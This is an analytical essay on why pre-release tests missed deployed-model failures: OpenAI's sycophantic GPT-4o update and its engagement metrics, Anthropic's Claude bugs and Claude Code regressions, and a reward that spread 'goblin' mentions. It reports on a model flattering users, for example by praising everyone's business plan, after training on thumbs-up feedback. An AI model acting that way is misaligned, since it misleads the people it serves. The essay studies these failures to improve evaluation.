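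The A/B tests could not have caught the problem, and adding more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong version. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs up, so the tests largely measured what the training had optimized. Live tests had revealed a problem with version 12 of Meta's AI characters because people wrote less to it, but people came back more to HH, the OpenAI version.

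Counting return visits, as Bing did, would therefore have failed here too, because it favoured HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days. HH also differed from the older version in other ways, so some of the extra visits may have been for good reasons.

Users liked HH in the test but hated it after release. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) raises the possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. Another likely reason for the difference is that people in an A/B test can't compare the responses they get. Someone whose business plan gets high praise may believe it until they see that ChatGPT has praised everyone else's plan too.

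Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. In search, the person with the need makes the best judge. But an assistant's answer may be about the person who asked, which gives them a reason to prefer a pleasant one. A stranger who reads the conversation knows less about what the user wanted but has no reason to enjoy the flattery.

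The expert testers did notice something, and OpenAI concluded that it should have listened. One case can't establish a general rule that companies should heed their testers, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers object to updates that turn out fine. Suppose 5 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 4 of those and to 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of their 23 objections are right, and a company that blocked every update they objected to would hold back 19 good ones. But it could feasibly investigate all 23 objections. If the Slack channel existed, OpenAI's staff already knew what to test for.

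### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

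The public can check some of these promises more easily than others:

| Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Reduce sycophancy | GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating |
| Offer several personalities | Users can choose one and adjust its warmth |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | A note in January 2026 announced a more conversational default style but gave no limitations |
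| Block releases over behaviour | Hard to verify, since companies rarely announce what they did not release |

The January announcement is in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The evidence on GPT-5 is better because some of it comes from outsiders. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI said it had since improved its safeguards for these. A better model is what one would hope to see if OpenAI now runs the tests it promised, but it does not prove that OpenAI runs them.

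### The weight of engagement

OpenAI attributes the release to "positive signals" from users. According to press reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one signal that mattered was the share of people who returned each day or week, which had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI's own records of HH provide a counterexample to that reasoning.

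In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

Two months later Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (*The Wall Street Journal*) that these signals include one-click feedback from users. They write that relying on this feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had significantly raised the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. According to them, Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects and can now get the benefits.

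That could be right. A thumbs down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and testing for sycophancy gives some protection against training a model to flatter. But the feedback is as biased as it was in April, so the protection depends on whether the new tests catch the next bad behavior the feedback rewards.

Lambert disagrees that companies are chasing engagement. He wrote in May 2025 that people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories had told him that increasing engagement "isn't remotely on their radar", and he considers the GPT-4o update a simple mistake. His account and the *Times*'s can both be true, because the people who train a model may never think about return visits, but if managers pick the candidate model with the most return visits, the product will change as if it had been trained to increase them.

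### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Platformer, a technology newsletter, judged the new model clearly better at coding, creative writing and other tasks, yet users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates how many people liked the model, because free users could no longer choose it.

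These people wanted a model that Altman had called too sycophantic, though not HH, which had been available for only a few days. They had used the model for months, so a hasty click can't explain their preference.

Two studies examined what users wrote online about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered roughly 57,000 classifiable posts. Slightly more of these were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3 per cent) than about experiences with the model (14.9 per cent). Many protesters were therefore objecting to how OpenAI removed the model, so their posts don't simply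 show a preference for flattery.

It is harder to tell whether users' attachment to GPT-4o shows that it was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On that view, the protests are a symptom of the tuning. But by the same reasoning, we would dismiss anyone who misses a product that helped them, including the customer who complained that losing GPT-4o without notice hurt their business. Posts written in the first weeks of anger can't distinguish people the model helped from people who were only attached to it. A later survey could, by asking the same people how they were doing without it.

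### Faults that Claude's users found first

OpenAI's live tests worked as designed but measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's tests measured something reasonable but didn't cover the conditions in which Claude was failing.

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Claude's answers had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced this to three bugs in the systems that run the model on several kinds of hardware. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. According to Anthropic's status page, which Willison quotes, the longest-running fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for most of that time.

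Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison notes that the company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported.

Arithmetic makes a rare fault even harder to find. Suppose Claude normally completes 80 per cent of test tasks, and a bug cuts that to 40 per cent on the requests it affects. If it affects a share $f$ of requests, the average score falls by $0.4f$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, a tester needs about

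$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.8\times0.2}{(0.4f)^2}$$

tasks before the bug and as many again after it. When the bug affects 16 per cent of requests, that is about 610 tasks. When it affects 1 per cent, it is about 157,000. Yet at 1 per cent, every million requests would include 10,000 bad ones, so users would be sure to notice before a test of ordinary size did.

It happened again the next spring, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, blames three changes:

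| Change | Result of Anthropic's tests | Days until it was undone |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster replies | Slightly less capable, much faster | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | No problem found | 15 |
| An instruction to keep replies short | No problem found in several weeks | 4 |

The first was closer to OpenAI's mistake. Anthropic's tests measured the loss of ability, but the company underestimated how much its customers would mind. Customers said they would rather wait for better answers.

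The second was a bug that made Claude Code delete its old reasoning at every later step, instead of just once as intended, so it kept losing the reasons for its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

Anthropic found the third fault by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared in both models Anthropic tested.

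Users' complaints were valuable but imprecise. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on them on 14 April, after Anthropic had dealt with the first two faults and before it introduced the third. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's instructions on a broad set of evaluations, and release risky changes gradually.

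### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, a case that involved both a faulty reward and a gap in testing. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and an investigation found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, although no evaluation had failed.

The goblins came from a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

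The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had trained later models partly on earlier models' answers, including those that mentioned goblins. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they tried that model for programming, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress such mentions.
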